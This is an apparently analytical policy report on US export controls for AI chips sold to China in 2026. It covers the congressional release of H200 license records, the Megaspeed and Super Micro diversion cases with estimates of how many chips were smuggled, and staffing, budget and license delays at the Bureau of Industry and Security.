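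These replies address the charge of illegality, which few critics had made, but do not explain how New Matrix passed. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that, according to the committee, every application from the two companies had rated the risk of diversion as "low."

Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called New Matrix and Maginfra "fake companies." Accounts of his remarks differ on whether he said BIS had approved sales to them or only that approval would be alarming. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, supported the release and said BIS seemed to have approved the licenses "with little scrutiny."

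### How a committee can publish license files

ECRA protects from disclosure everything a company submits with a license application, as well as the decision itself. The Justice Department interpreted the earlier statute's version of this protection as meant to keep "confidential trade information" from the public (Justice Department). An exporter has to tell BIS who its customers are, how much they are buying and how they guard their premises, all of which would interest its competitors.

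Under the U.S. Code, committee leaders can obtain the files despite this protection, and the full committee can publish them if it finds that withholding them is contrary to the national interest.

ECRA does not set a test for the national interest or give the exporter a right to a hearing. The committee does not need the agreement of the Commerce Secretary, the other chamber or the President, so a majority of a single committee can publish information that the law otherwise keeps confidential. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) presents the release as Mast's own act, but the law does not let a chairman do this alone, and the members voted before the release.

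The same committee had used the power at least twice before. In October 2021, when Democrats held the majority, it granted a request from Michael McCaul, then its senior Republican, to publish licenses for suppliers of Huawei and of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Deccan Herald's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for US goods* reports 113 licenses worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's. In March 2023 McCaul, by then chairman, released figures for the first quarter of 2022. They showed 192 approvals worth over $23 billion for sales to companies on the Entity List, according to Reuters' *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms*.

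Commerce objected in 2021, with some justification, that an "arbitrary snapshot" risked politicizing licensing and misrepresenting the government's decisions. Of Huawei's 113 licenses, 80 were for non-sensitive goods that needed a license only because Huawei was the buyer, and companies used only about half of the licenses they received. The total of $103 billion made the exports sound larger and more dangerous than they were. The 2026 records are less misleading because they cover one class of powerful chip and list the number of chips instead of their dollar value, though approved sales still differ from actual shipments.

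### What publication revealed and what it cost

Before November 19, outsiders knew that BIS was approving H200 sales and had learned some of the buyers' names from the press. The records revealed how many chips BIS had approved and what share was meant for companies on the Pentagon's list. The total was close to the number Khawam had estimated the cap would allow for the H200 alone. The match may be a coincidence, because AMD's chips count against a separate cap.

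The release did moderate harm by exposing trade secrets. Nvidia and AMD compete for Tencent, ByteDance and DiDi, and each can now see what the other was cleared to sell them. Reports of the release include no prices, and the information was six months old. AMD's shares fell 7.7 percent that day and Nvidia's 3.3 percent, but the whole market dropped, and AMD was also facing reports from a short seller's affiliate about its ties to Beijing (Arab News).

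A more serious concern is that publication could make applicants less candid. BIS relies on applicants to describe their customers' weaknesses as well as their strengths, and a company that expects to see its application online will write it with its lawyers and shareholders in mind. Luciano Racco, a trade lawyer, raised a related concern with Export Compliance Daily (2025) about reports that go only to Congress. He said exporters might hesitate to apply at all if members could open inquiries into their sales, and that a leaked report would damage a company's reputation before any lawsuit could help. Still, the applicants who rated every sale as low risk were not very candid even when their applications were secret.

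The release was diplomatically awkward because it came on the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Beijing probably learned little from it, since Chinese companies had needed their own government's permission to import the chips. Disclosing the agencies' reasons for each decision would have been more harmful, because they might reveal what American intelligence knows about a buyer. The committee could tell the public who is buying, and how much, without publishing those reasons.

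Publishing the records has so far led to more scrutiny than change. Nvidia had already stopped its shipments, and Lutnick had agreed the day before publication to testify to the Senate Banking Committee. BIS could use the records to look again at New Matrix and the other unfamiliar names.

### Why the figures came six months late

The tables are dated May 11, 192 days before the committee released them. Congress had passed a law in July 2025 to get licensing data regularly, and Trump signed it that August. Steptoe calculated that the first yearly report was due by August 19, 2026.

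But that report would not have included these licenses, because the law covers only buyers on the Entity List or the military end-user list. The January rule excludes those same buyers from case-by-case review, so the report would omit nearly any H200 sale that qualifies for such review. Tencent and Alibaba were on neither list.

Congress wrote the law out of concern over the licenses that McCaul had publicized for suppliers of Huawei and SMIC, but BIS had largely stopped granting such licenses by the time the law took effect. BIS's *FY 2025 Annual Report* counts only 16 new licenses for companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025. The older annual report that ECRA requires has the same gap, since it need only summarize approvals for "proscribed persons."

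Members therefore had to ask for the files, and on December 22, 2025, Warren and Meeks requested every H200 application from a Chinese buyer and notice of each approval within 48 hours. As ranking members, they had a right to the information under ECRA, but the law sets no deadline for an answer. It is also unclear whether a request can require BIS to keep reporting approvals as it makes them.

The committee may have caused some of the delay. BIS says it kept Congress informed, and the committee's announcement gives no date for its receipt of the tables. In 2021 the committee got the Huawei and SMIC data in May and published it in October. Members who have seen confidential figures cannot quote them in a speech or hearing until the full committee votes, so Congress can have the information months before it can influence a debate. Mast accused Nvidia in January of fighting to sell "millions"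 of chips to Alibaba and Tencent, but he did not support the charge with official numbers until November.

Congress could require advance notice of each license, as Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would. A smaller fix would extend the 2025 law to every license for advanced AI chips in China, whoever the buyer is, and make the report quarterly. This would add little work, since BIS expected the January rule to bring in only about 100 more applications a year, and the May tables covered 21.

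Racco warned that applications that would be reported to Congress would take longer to process, because officials would check them more carefully. For these chips, that would be as much a benefit as a drawback. The 2025 law exempts aggregate statistics from confidentiality, so BIS could also publish quarterly totals of chips approved and shipped without naming customers.

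## Megaspeed and the enforcement of chip controls

The conditions on H200 sales bind companies that apply for a license, but BIS also has to find the chips that move without one. Its best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, the Justice Department took over in late 2025, and BIS put the company on the Entity List on November 23, 2026. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Congress is now asking why BIS waited so long to restrict it.

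### From inspection to prosecution

BIS employs special agents, who are criminal investigators, and posts export control officers at some American embassies and consulates. Much of the officers' work is end-use checks, in which an official visits a foreign buyer before or after a shipment to see whether the buyer is genuine and the goods are where they should be. American officials have no police powers abroad, so they need the cooperation of the host government and usually the buyer. The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* describes the June 2025 check on Megaspeed as voluntary.

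If BIS suspects diversion, it can respond in several ways, which require different amounts of evidence.

| Measure | Who decides | What it takes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | BIS | A judgment that an export carries too much risk | One company needs a license for that export |
| Temporary denial order | BIS | Evidence that a violation is imminent | Cuts a company off from US-controlled goods for up to 180 days, renewable |
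| Entity List | A majority of the End-User Review Committee, then publication by Commerce | Specific facts showing a significant risk | Suppliers need a license, which BIS will probably refuse |
| Civil penalty | BIS, with a hearing if the company contests it | Proof that a violation probably happened, even by mistake | A fine or loss of export privileges |
| Criminal charge | Justice Department | Proof beyond reasonable doubt of a willful violation | Prison or a fine |

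A criminal investigation doesn't stop shipments, but BIS can use the other measures while prosecutors build their case. Referrals to the Justice Department are routine, and the Commerce and Justice Departments have jointly led the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which handles such cases, since 2023. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarizes a joint statement of November 16, 2026, in which the departments counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations. Commerce also said that its monetary penalties had risen eighteen-fold over the Biden administration's, but that figure covers all export control cases.

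### How many chips smugglers have moved

The most detailed public estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the computing power smuggled into China through the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a Blackwell counts as more than one. The median is about a third of China's total AI computing power. It is also three-quarters of the number of chips BIS had approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026, and the smuggled chips had already arrived.

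Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways. The first starts with chips that left the legal supply chain. Cases in indictments and press investigations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of about 530,000.

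The second estimate is based on sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers advertise. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely number of chips each sells in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave a median of about 700,000. It then averaged random draws from the two distributions, with more weight on the first. This raised the combined median because both distributions have a long tail of high values.

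The assumed detection rate matters most to the first estimate. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allowed for 10 to 80 percent. At 80 percent, the same evidence would imply less than a third as many smuggled chips as at 25 percent.

Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for 89 percent of the detected total. The Megaspeed figure is the less certain of the two, and Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of those chips reached China. The two methods are also not independent, because both include five of the same smaller cases. The true range may therefore be wider than the published one.

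Earlier estimates are compatible with Epoch AI's estimate but don't confirm it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, within a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and Epoch AI took much of its method for counting dealers from CNAS. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces but called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

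Trade statistics are another way to check for smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap. Legal shipments through a third country could also explain part of it, because an importer may record where a server was made, while an exporter may record where it was shipped next.

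The visible purchases are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

### Super Micro and the dummy servers

The largest criminal case involves Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced an indictment, unsealed on March 19, 2026, of three people associated with the company: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom the indictment calls a "fixer."

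The indictment values the scheme at about $2.5 billion, the amount a company in Southeast Asia paid for servers. Prosecutors say most of those servers went on to China, but Epoch AI points out that the indictment specifically traces only $510 million worth there, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI also concludes that the Southeast Asian company was probably not Megaspeed, though press accounts sometimes conflate the two cases.

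The alleged cover-up shows how an end-use check that relies on counting servers and reading their labels can fail. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the indictment alleges that Sun helped stage "dummy" servers in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce officer who had come to inspect equipment that was already in China. Conspirators used a hair dryer to move serial numbers onto the fakes, according to UA.News' *In the US, Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

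Sun pleaded guilty on October 8 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. His plea does not prove the charges against the others. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, said in August that an independent review had found that its current senior management did not know of the alleged scheme.

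Epoch AI notes that BIS stopped Super Micro's shipments to the Southeast Asian company well before the indictment became public. BIS could therefore block a suspected diverter without waiting for prosecutors or revealing their case.

A smaller case shows how policy can undercut enforcement. On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, partly by relabeling them with a made-up brand name. The same day, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China (Park, 2025, *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*).

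### Megaspeed before the transfer

Megaspeed came out of a Chinese gaming company in 2023. On November 10, 2023, an entity owned by Alice Huang, Megaspeed's chief executive, sold the company to a Singapore owner, and four days later Nvidia certified it as an official cloud partner. In January 2024 Megaspeed agreed to rent computing power to a unit of Alibaba, which Washington allowed at the time. Its subsidiaries began importing Nvidia chips into Malaysia and Indonesia that June. These dates come from The Business Times.

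BIS opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. That September, an official visited the company's data center in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes. Officials suspected that the company might ship the boxes elsewhere after the inspection and that some chips had already gone to China, but they had no conclusive evidence. This account comes from *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of a New York Times report.

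In May 2025 BIS asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. On June 24, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check and interviewed Alice Huang, and Singapore seized her passport. Singapore says it first learned of Washington's interest in Megaspeed that day. According to the Arabic summary, American officials had raised their concerns with Singapore after the September visit, so one of these accounts is wrong or incomplete.

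Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list that same month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, later testified that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let visitors look inside some boxes. Nvidia did not mention the list in October, when it said it had no reason to believe anyone had diverted the products.

The most concrete evidence against Megaspeed is that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to Bloomberg, while Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 did not necessarily go to China. After Bloomberg asked about the difference, Nvidia visited separate Megaspeed warehouses and found some of the Blackwell boards there, though an official would not say how many. Bloomberg has since reported, citing filings with Chinese regulators, that Chinese companies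 linked to Megaspeed and Alice Huang installed smuggled Nvidia chips in Shanghai. The US government has not publicly made such a finding.

In November 2025, five months after Nvidia added Megaspeed to its list, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported 17,544 Blackwell chips from a company that assembles Nvidia hardware. If rated as B300s, the chips have as much computing power as about 60,000 H100s. Nvidia says it refuses such sales when an assembler identifies the buyer, but its general counsel, Tim Teter, indicated in testimony that Nvidia might not have told assemblers about the block. The import was probably legal because Megaspeed had a Singaporean owner and BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license.

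### The email from Nvidia's general counsel

Jensen Huang testified that Alice Huang, who was under investigation, called him in summer 2025 after Singapore detained her, and that he asked Teter whether he knew anything about it. Teter testified that he learned of a meeting about the detention that included both Huangs, a Megaspeed lawyer and two Nvidia executives. He understood that Nvidia executives wanted him to find out what was happening. Late that summer, he asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether the bureau had been involved in the detention.

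In August, Teter also emailed the BIS investigators to ask for a meeting and wrote that Kessler had given him permission to contact them, according to a New York Times report relayed by IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*. The investigators declined, and Teter questioned their refusal. The investigators forwarded the email to Kessler, who replied within hours that they should handle the case according to regulations.

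Agents often talk to companies about matters involving those companies, and Nvidia held records the investigators needed. But the investigators were alarmed that Teter had invoked their superior in a case in which they had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject. Some thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia broke government procedure and might have tainted the case, according to Drudge Retort's *Commerce Dept. Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention*, which reposts the opening of the Times report.

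The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the case. The transfer was unusual because Commerce agents had spent months on the investigation and could have sought administrative restrictions themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*.

The evidence doesn't establish that Nvidia got an investigation stopped. Nobody has produced an order from Kessler to share information or treat Megaspeed leniently, and a criminal investigation is usually worse for a suspect than an administrative one. If the agents feared that the case was compromised, moving it outside Kessler's chain of command would have protected it. However, the Times reported that the way officials handled the transfer may have delayed efforts to stop shipments to Megaspeed. Commerce says it followed regulations, and Nvidia says it contacted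 officials to provide information and seek guidance.

### The listing of November 2026

The case became a political crisis in late October 2026, when the press reported that Jensen Huang had a close relationship with Alice Huang and that US intelligence officials believed she worked for China. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that investigators reached no conclusion on whether she was a spy, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. China calls the accusation groundless.

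On November 13, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for the delay in listing Megaspeed, saying that "Commerce has the pen," as CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him* reports. Three days later, Commerce and Justice published their joint statement. Officials seldom discuss an investigation before it ends, and El País' *EE.UU. abre una causa penal contra Megaspeed* interpreted the statement as a response to the criticism. BIS listed Megaspeed and six related companies the following week.

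The listing is an official judgment that there is a significant risk of diversion, not a finding that diversion took place. One of the six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, which had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and promised to challenge it, saying Apex had never diverted controlled chips, according to bdnews24. Megaspeed says inspections by American and Malaysian officials and by Nvidia found no violations. It has also said it is investigating suspected diversion internally and that Alice Huang left in August 2025.

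Chris McGuire, the former official who had criticized the H200 licenses, argued that the listing had "ZERO effect." BIS had not extended it to foreign-made goods produced with American technology, and Nvidia's chips are made outside the United States, according to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026). He may have overstated the problem, since most sales to Megaspeed's sites already needed a license under the remote access rule. But if BIS relaxes that rule, the gap in the listing will matter.

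### The committees and Secretary Lutnick

House Democrats, still in the minority, asked Commerce in November to keep its records on the case. They also opened inquiries into whether Nvidia had influenced the Megaspeed investigation and whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family interests had affected his decisions. Cantor Fitzgerald, the investment bank Lutnick ran before joining the government and his sons now run, held about $1.2 billion in Nvidia stock at the time, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick to testify about Nvidia before Senate committee*. A bank can hold shares for clients or trading, and nobody has found wrongdoing.

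The minority's requests depended on cooperation. The ranking members' right to files under ECRA should cover Nvidia's sales records, but probably not emails between Kessler and his agents, the kind of document most likely to settle the question of influence.

Republican chairmen had more leverage. On November 13, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, asked Jensen Huang and Lutnick to testify, and warned Huang that he was ready to use subpoenas. On December 1, he ordered Commerce to keep all documents on Nvidia and Megaspeed. Two days later, he demanded that Nvidia do the same, "no matter how tangential" it considered a record, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

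Two House committees questioned Huang in private for nearly 11 hours on December 1 and Teter the next day. Lawmakers said Teter had contradicted Huang. Brian Mast, the House Foreign Affairs chairman, complained of Huang's "willful blindness" and said Nvidia seemed to have the compliance controls of a video game company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

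At the public hearing on December 3, Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the leak occurred "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer," according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said that Nvidia had complied with the law and still had no proof against Megaspeed. He also said he had known of government investigations into Megaspeed since 2024, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. In November 2025, he had told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" anywhere. Senator Elizabeth Warren called that a lie, but Huang said his statements were truthful.

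Congress has learned more from the hearings about Nvidia than about BIS, because no Commerce official has yet testified on Megaspeed. Lutnick had agreed to appear on December 10. On December 1 the committee said he had changed his mind, and Scott called the reversal "troubling and potentially telling," according to The Straits Times' *White House says Lutnick to testify about Nvidia exports before Senate committee*. The White House denied a report that it had told him to stay away.

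The next day the committee announced a sworn, closed-door interview with Lutnick on December 17. Warren and Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, objected and said he should answer in public, according to Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick to testify under oath in Senate probe into Nvidia controversy*. Lutnick then said on social media that he would accept a public hearing on that date. On December 3 the committee approved Tillis's motion to subpoena him if he fails to appear, according to CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*. Scott and the House Foreign Affairs Committee have also asked Kessler to testify, but neither had a date for his testimony as of early December.

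Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and could then issue subpoenas without Republican votes. Warren and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrats on the two committees that oversee BIS, would ordinarily become their chairs. Meeks has said that if Congress does not get answers this year, "Democrats will get them next year" (Singh, *US lawmakers step up pressure on Howard Lutnick as Nvidia row deepens*). Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, has promised to investigate both the administration and Nvidia's leadership (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

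### Agents, influence or policy

A shortage of agents explains part of BIS's record. Nine months passed between the visit that found unopened boxes and the next known check on Megaspeed, and the Super Micro defendants evidently thought they could fool an inspector. With more people in the region, BIS could have returned unannounced, opened boxes and matched serial numbers to running servers. But BIS opened a case on Megaspeed within months of the first imports, obtained Nvidia's records and questioned Megaspeed's chief executive. By June 2025 it knew enough to worry, and it could have listed the company with little work.

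The evidence for outside influence is suggestive but incomplete. Nvidia's lawyer contacted the investigators and said he had their boss's permission, the agents objected, and the case left the bureau. The timing fits improper pressure and a precaution against it equally well. Kessler, the agents and the prosecutors who asked for the transfer could clarify which it was, but none of them has testified about it in public.

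Policy best explains the delay in listing Megaspeed. BIS was adding no one to the Entity List at the time, so it was not treating Megaspeed differently. Other departments had proposed the listing, but Commerce did not act on it, and BIS announced no new evidence when it finally listed the company. The administration had also dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, and it later shelved a draft rule for Malaysia and Thailand after Malaysia objected. Trump acknowledged in November that Bessent and Lutnick disagreed over how firmly to stop China from using chips in foreign data centers.

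A listing after October 2025 would have revealed little to the suspect, because agents had already interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive and The New York Times had reported the investigation that month. Protecting the criminal case would therefore be a weak reason for Commerce to have held off. A listing might also have stopped the assembler's November shipments if BIS had written it to cover foreign-made chips.

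The policy explanation accounts for the listing but not the transfer, so influence could still have played a part in the case. The Commerce Department records that Scott ordered preserved should show whether anyone there linked the two.

### Remedies and the criminal case

If the main problem is capacity, Congress should pay for more agents and export control officers, and judge them by repeat visits and verified serial numbers rather than the number of checks. Whistleblower awards would help where inspections fail. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when their tips lead to large penalties, and a share of the fine on a billion-dollar scheme would be a strong incentive. A warehouse worker who saw someone move labels onto dummy servers could have told BIS more than its inspector could see. BIS would need staff to sort the tips,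 including false ones from competitors.

Contact logs are the easiest way to guard against improper influence. Kessler and his deputies would have to record every approach from a company or its lawyers about an open case, and send the log to Commerce's inspector general. Companies could still call, because BIS would lose useful information if it cut off contact. Nvidia, for example, says that it regularly passes on what its staff see in the field. With a log, the inspector general could have known of Teter's approach within weeks, and Congress would not have had to learn of it from a newspaper 15 months later.

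An inspector general could also review what happened in 2025. The office can read internal emails and interview agents confidentially, and it can publish its conclusions without revealing evidence against Megaspeed. It has no authority over the Justice Department, which has its own inspector general, so a full account of the transfer would need reviews by both offices.

If Commerce did not want an earlier listing, neither agents nor logs would have produced one. The deadline that Senators Blackburn and Kelly's bill sets for listing votes would address that problem better.

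Congress can damage a prosecution by investigating alongside it. In 1990 an appeals court set aside Oliver North's Iran-Contra convictions because witnesses might have drawn on testimony he had given Congress under immunity. That problem is unlikely here because Scott invited Huang to appear voluntarily. A more immediate risk is that witnesses can study each other's accounts. The House has already released the transcript of Huang's interview (The New York Times, *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Closed-Door Congressional Testimony*, 2026), while prosecutors are still investigating his company's customer.

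The committees can reduce the risk by asking about the government's conduct and leaving the evidence against Megaspeed to prosecutors. Lutnick can say who proposed the listing, when, and why he did not publish it, without discussing where any chip went. Kessler can describe his conversation with Teter. If either refuses to answer because the criminal case is open, senators can point out that the two departments published their own timeline of the case in November.

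## Staff, money and license delays at BIS

Lawmakers in both parties often blame BIS's failures on its small size. The bureau had about 530 employees in late 2024 and had lost nearly a fifth of them by spring 2026. Licenses take longer than they did in 2023, and some applications have been pending for more than a year. Congress raised the bureau's budget in January 2026, and most of the increase is going to enforcement. But some of the longest delays seem to start after the licensing staff finish their work, so hiring more staff would do little to shorten them.

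### How long licenses take

BIS's average processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, while it handled fewer applications. It processed about 30,500 in calendar 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, compared with 37,943 in fiscal 2023. Marine Link reports that BIS approved 85 percent of the 2023 applications, denied 2 percent, and returned the rest without acting on them.

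Senator Warren cited both averages in a letter to Lutnick and Kessler on July 29, 2026, as evidence that the bureau's work had nearly stopped. She also wrote that BIS had processed 20 percent fewer applications in 2025 than its average for 2019 to 2023. She did not mention that the bureau's average for 2024 was already 60 days, which appears in the same annual report she used for the 2025 volume. On these figures, 22 of the 24 extra days came before Trump returned to office and before Kessler took over the bureau in March 2025.

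Exporters describe a much sharper slowdown. In the US-China Business Council (2026) survey, companies reported applications pending for one to two years, and 56 percent said comparable applications used to take one to three months. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed 31 exporters in early 2026. More than half reported average waits of over 180 days, and only 22 percent reported averages of 90 days or less. CSIS recruited the exporters through trade associations that want faster licensing, and about two-thirds were in the chip industry, so their applications were probably harder than most.

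The official average and the surveys can both be right. BIS's average covers only the applications it finished during the year, so one that has been pending for 14 months does not count until BIS decides it. Two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg, in a story that Transport Topics carried, that BIS processed about 25 percent fewer licenses in 2025. A third said that applications fell by 15 percent. If BIS kept up in 2024 and both figures are accurate, its backlog grew in 2025 by about a tenth of 2024's volume, or roughly 4,000 applications. Warren asked BIS how many applications it had received and processed, and the answers would replace this rough estimate with a count.

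### Whether the 90-day limit is law

The 90-day limit for resolving an application is a regulation. BIS calls it a "statutory benchmark" in its annual report, and Warren calls it a statutory requirement, but her footnote cites the EAR. GAO traces the timetable to Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, and to the section of the EAR that carries it out. ECRA authorized the existing regulations and procedures, and CSIS writes that it codified the order, but the only processing time in its text is a nonbinding 30-day goal. A President could therefore lengthen the limit without asking Congress.

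The regulation also takes away the other departments' say if they miss their deadline, but BIS faces no consequence for missing the 90-day limit, and the applicant has little prospect of enforcing it in court.

BIS told Congress that its average license processing time of 62 days was "significantly less" than the 90-day maximum, but thousands of applications could still have taken longer than 90 days.

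### How many people BIS has lost

Congress funded 403 positions at BIS in fiscal 2013 and 585 in fiscal 2024, according to GAO. More than half of the growth went to a new office that polices foreign technology in American supply chains, such as Chinese software in cars. Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247. Export Administration, the unit that reviews license applications and writes the rules, went from 217 to 218. In the decade to 2023, applications processed rose by 53 percent and yearly additions to the Entity List by 151 percent.

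At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of BIS's 585 positions were vacant, so about 533 people worked there. Head count has since fallen by 101, or 19 percent, according to personnel data in the April 2026 Bloomberg story. That leaves about 430. The loss of "roughly 20%" in Warren's letter is for the whole Commerce Department and comes from GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), a review of probationary employees and staffing across 11 agencies.

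Bloomberg also found that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's staff had left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licenses. Ten of the unit's twelve most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025. Nine of the senior officials who left had worked at BIS for a decade or more. Reporters compiled these figures from LinkedIn profiles, the bureau's website and interviews, and counted departures without subtracting new hires. A person familiar with the bureau's operations said many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked.

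BIS aimed to add 100 people by July 2026. Its annual report mentions a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff but gives no head count. Warren's first question was how many employees had left since January 20, 2025, and how many of them BIS had replaced.

### The budget from 2024 to 2027

Congress appropriates a single sum for BIS, and the bureau decides how much to spend on enforcement. The amounts below come from BIS's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026), Kessler's July testimony, and the House and Senate committee bills.

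| Fiscal year and stage | BIS total ($ million) | Enforcement ($ million) | Enforcement share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | 191 | 86 | 45% |
| 2025, enacted | 191 | – | – |
| 2026, requested | 303 | 192 | 63% |
| 2026, enacted | 235 | 122 | 52% |
| 2027, requested | 450 | 301 | 67% |
| 2027, House committee bill | 450 | – | – |
| 2027, Senate committee draft | 414 | – | – |

Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the 2027 request would raise enforcement funding by 147 percent, and the arithmetic is right. Enforcement positions would rise from 299 to 669, and enforcement officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65.

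Enforcement would get $179 million of the $215 million increase. Another $20 million would go to staff who investigate imports for the President's tariffs. Export Administration would get $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts, but Kessler said they would support enforcement, for example by determining whether a past shipment had needed a license. He described no increase for the officers who review new license applications, although exporters complain most about that part of the bureau.

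Congress has not enacted BIS's 2027 funding. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) voted 32 to 28 in May to approve a bill with the full $450 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a draft with $414 million on November 12. By late November the Senate had not passed any of the year's twelve spending bills, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). A stopgap law funds the government at largely 2026 levels through December 11, and Senator Patty Murray, who will lead the Senate committee next year, wants another that lasts into January.

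Congress may well cut the request before it becomes law. For 2026, the House committee also matched the President's request of $303 million (House Appropriations Committee, *House Report 119-272*), but BIS received $235 million. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) called a government shutdown after December 11 a growing possibility. BIS said the 43-day shutdown in late 2025 slowed license reviews in its own offices and at the other departments.

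### Too few people or decisions held at the top

A staff shortage is consistent with the slowdown between 2023 and 2024. Export Administration was no larger than a decade earlier, though it had taken on new controls on Russia and on chips for China. Some of what exporters report now also suggests a shortage. Respondents told CSIS that BIS was slow to assign officers to applications and lacked staff who understood semiconductors.

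The fall in output is also consistent with a staff shortage, though the evidence is rough. In 2023 BIS processed about 174 applications for each position in Export Administration. If a fifth of the unit had been missing throughout 2025, that year's figure would have been about 175. But people left gradually, some in 2026, so the unit had more staff than that for most of 2025 and processed fewer applications per person than in 2023. The shutdown accounts for some of the difference, and a pause that BIS leaders ordered soon after the administration took office probably does too. Bloomberg, which examined photographs of an officer's operating procedures, reported that licensing officers had instructions to stop processing applications and that the pause was still in effect in March 2025.

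The second explanation is that senior officials are holding applications back. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insists on being able to review and veto nearly every license, and that he has a computer system for doing so. His predecessors rarely weighed in on individual applications, and the rules give the under secretary a defined role only on appeal. When companies complain of delays, Kessler reportedly tells them to call him. Lutnick reportedly also demands the final word on some licenses.

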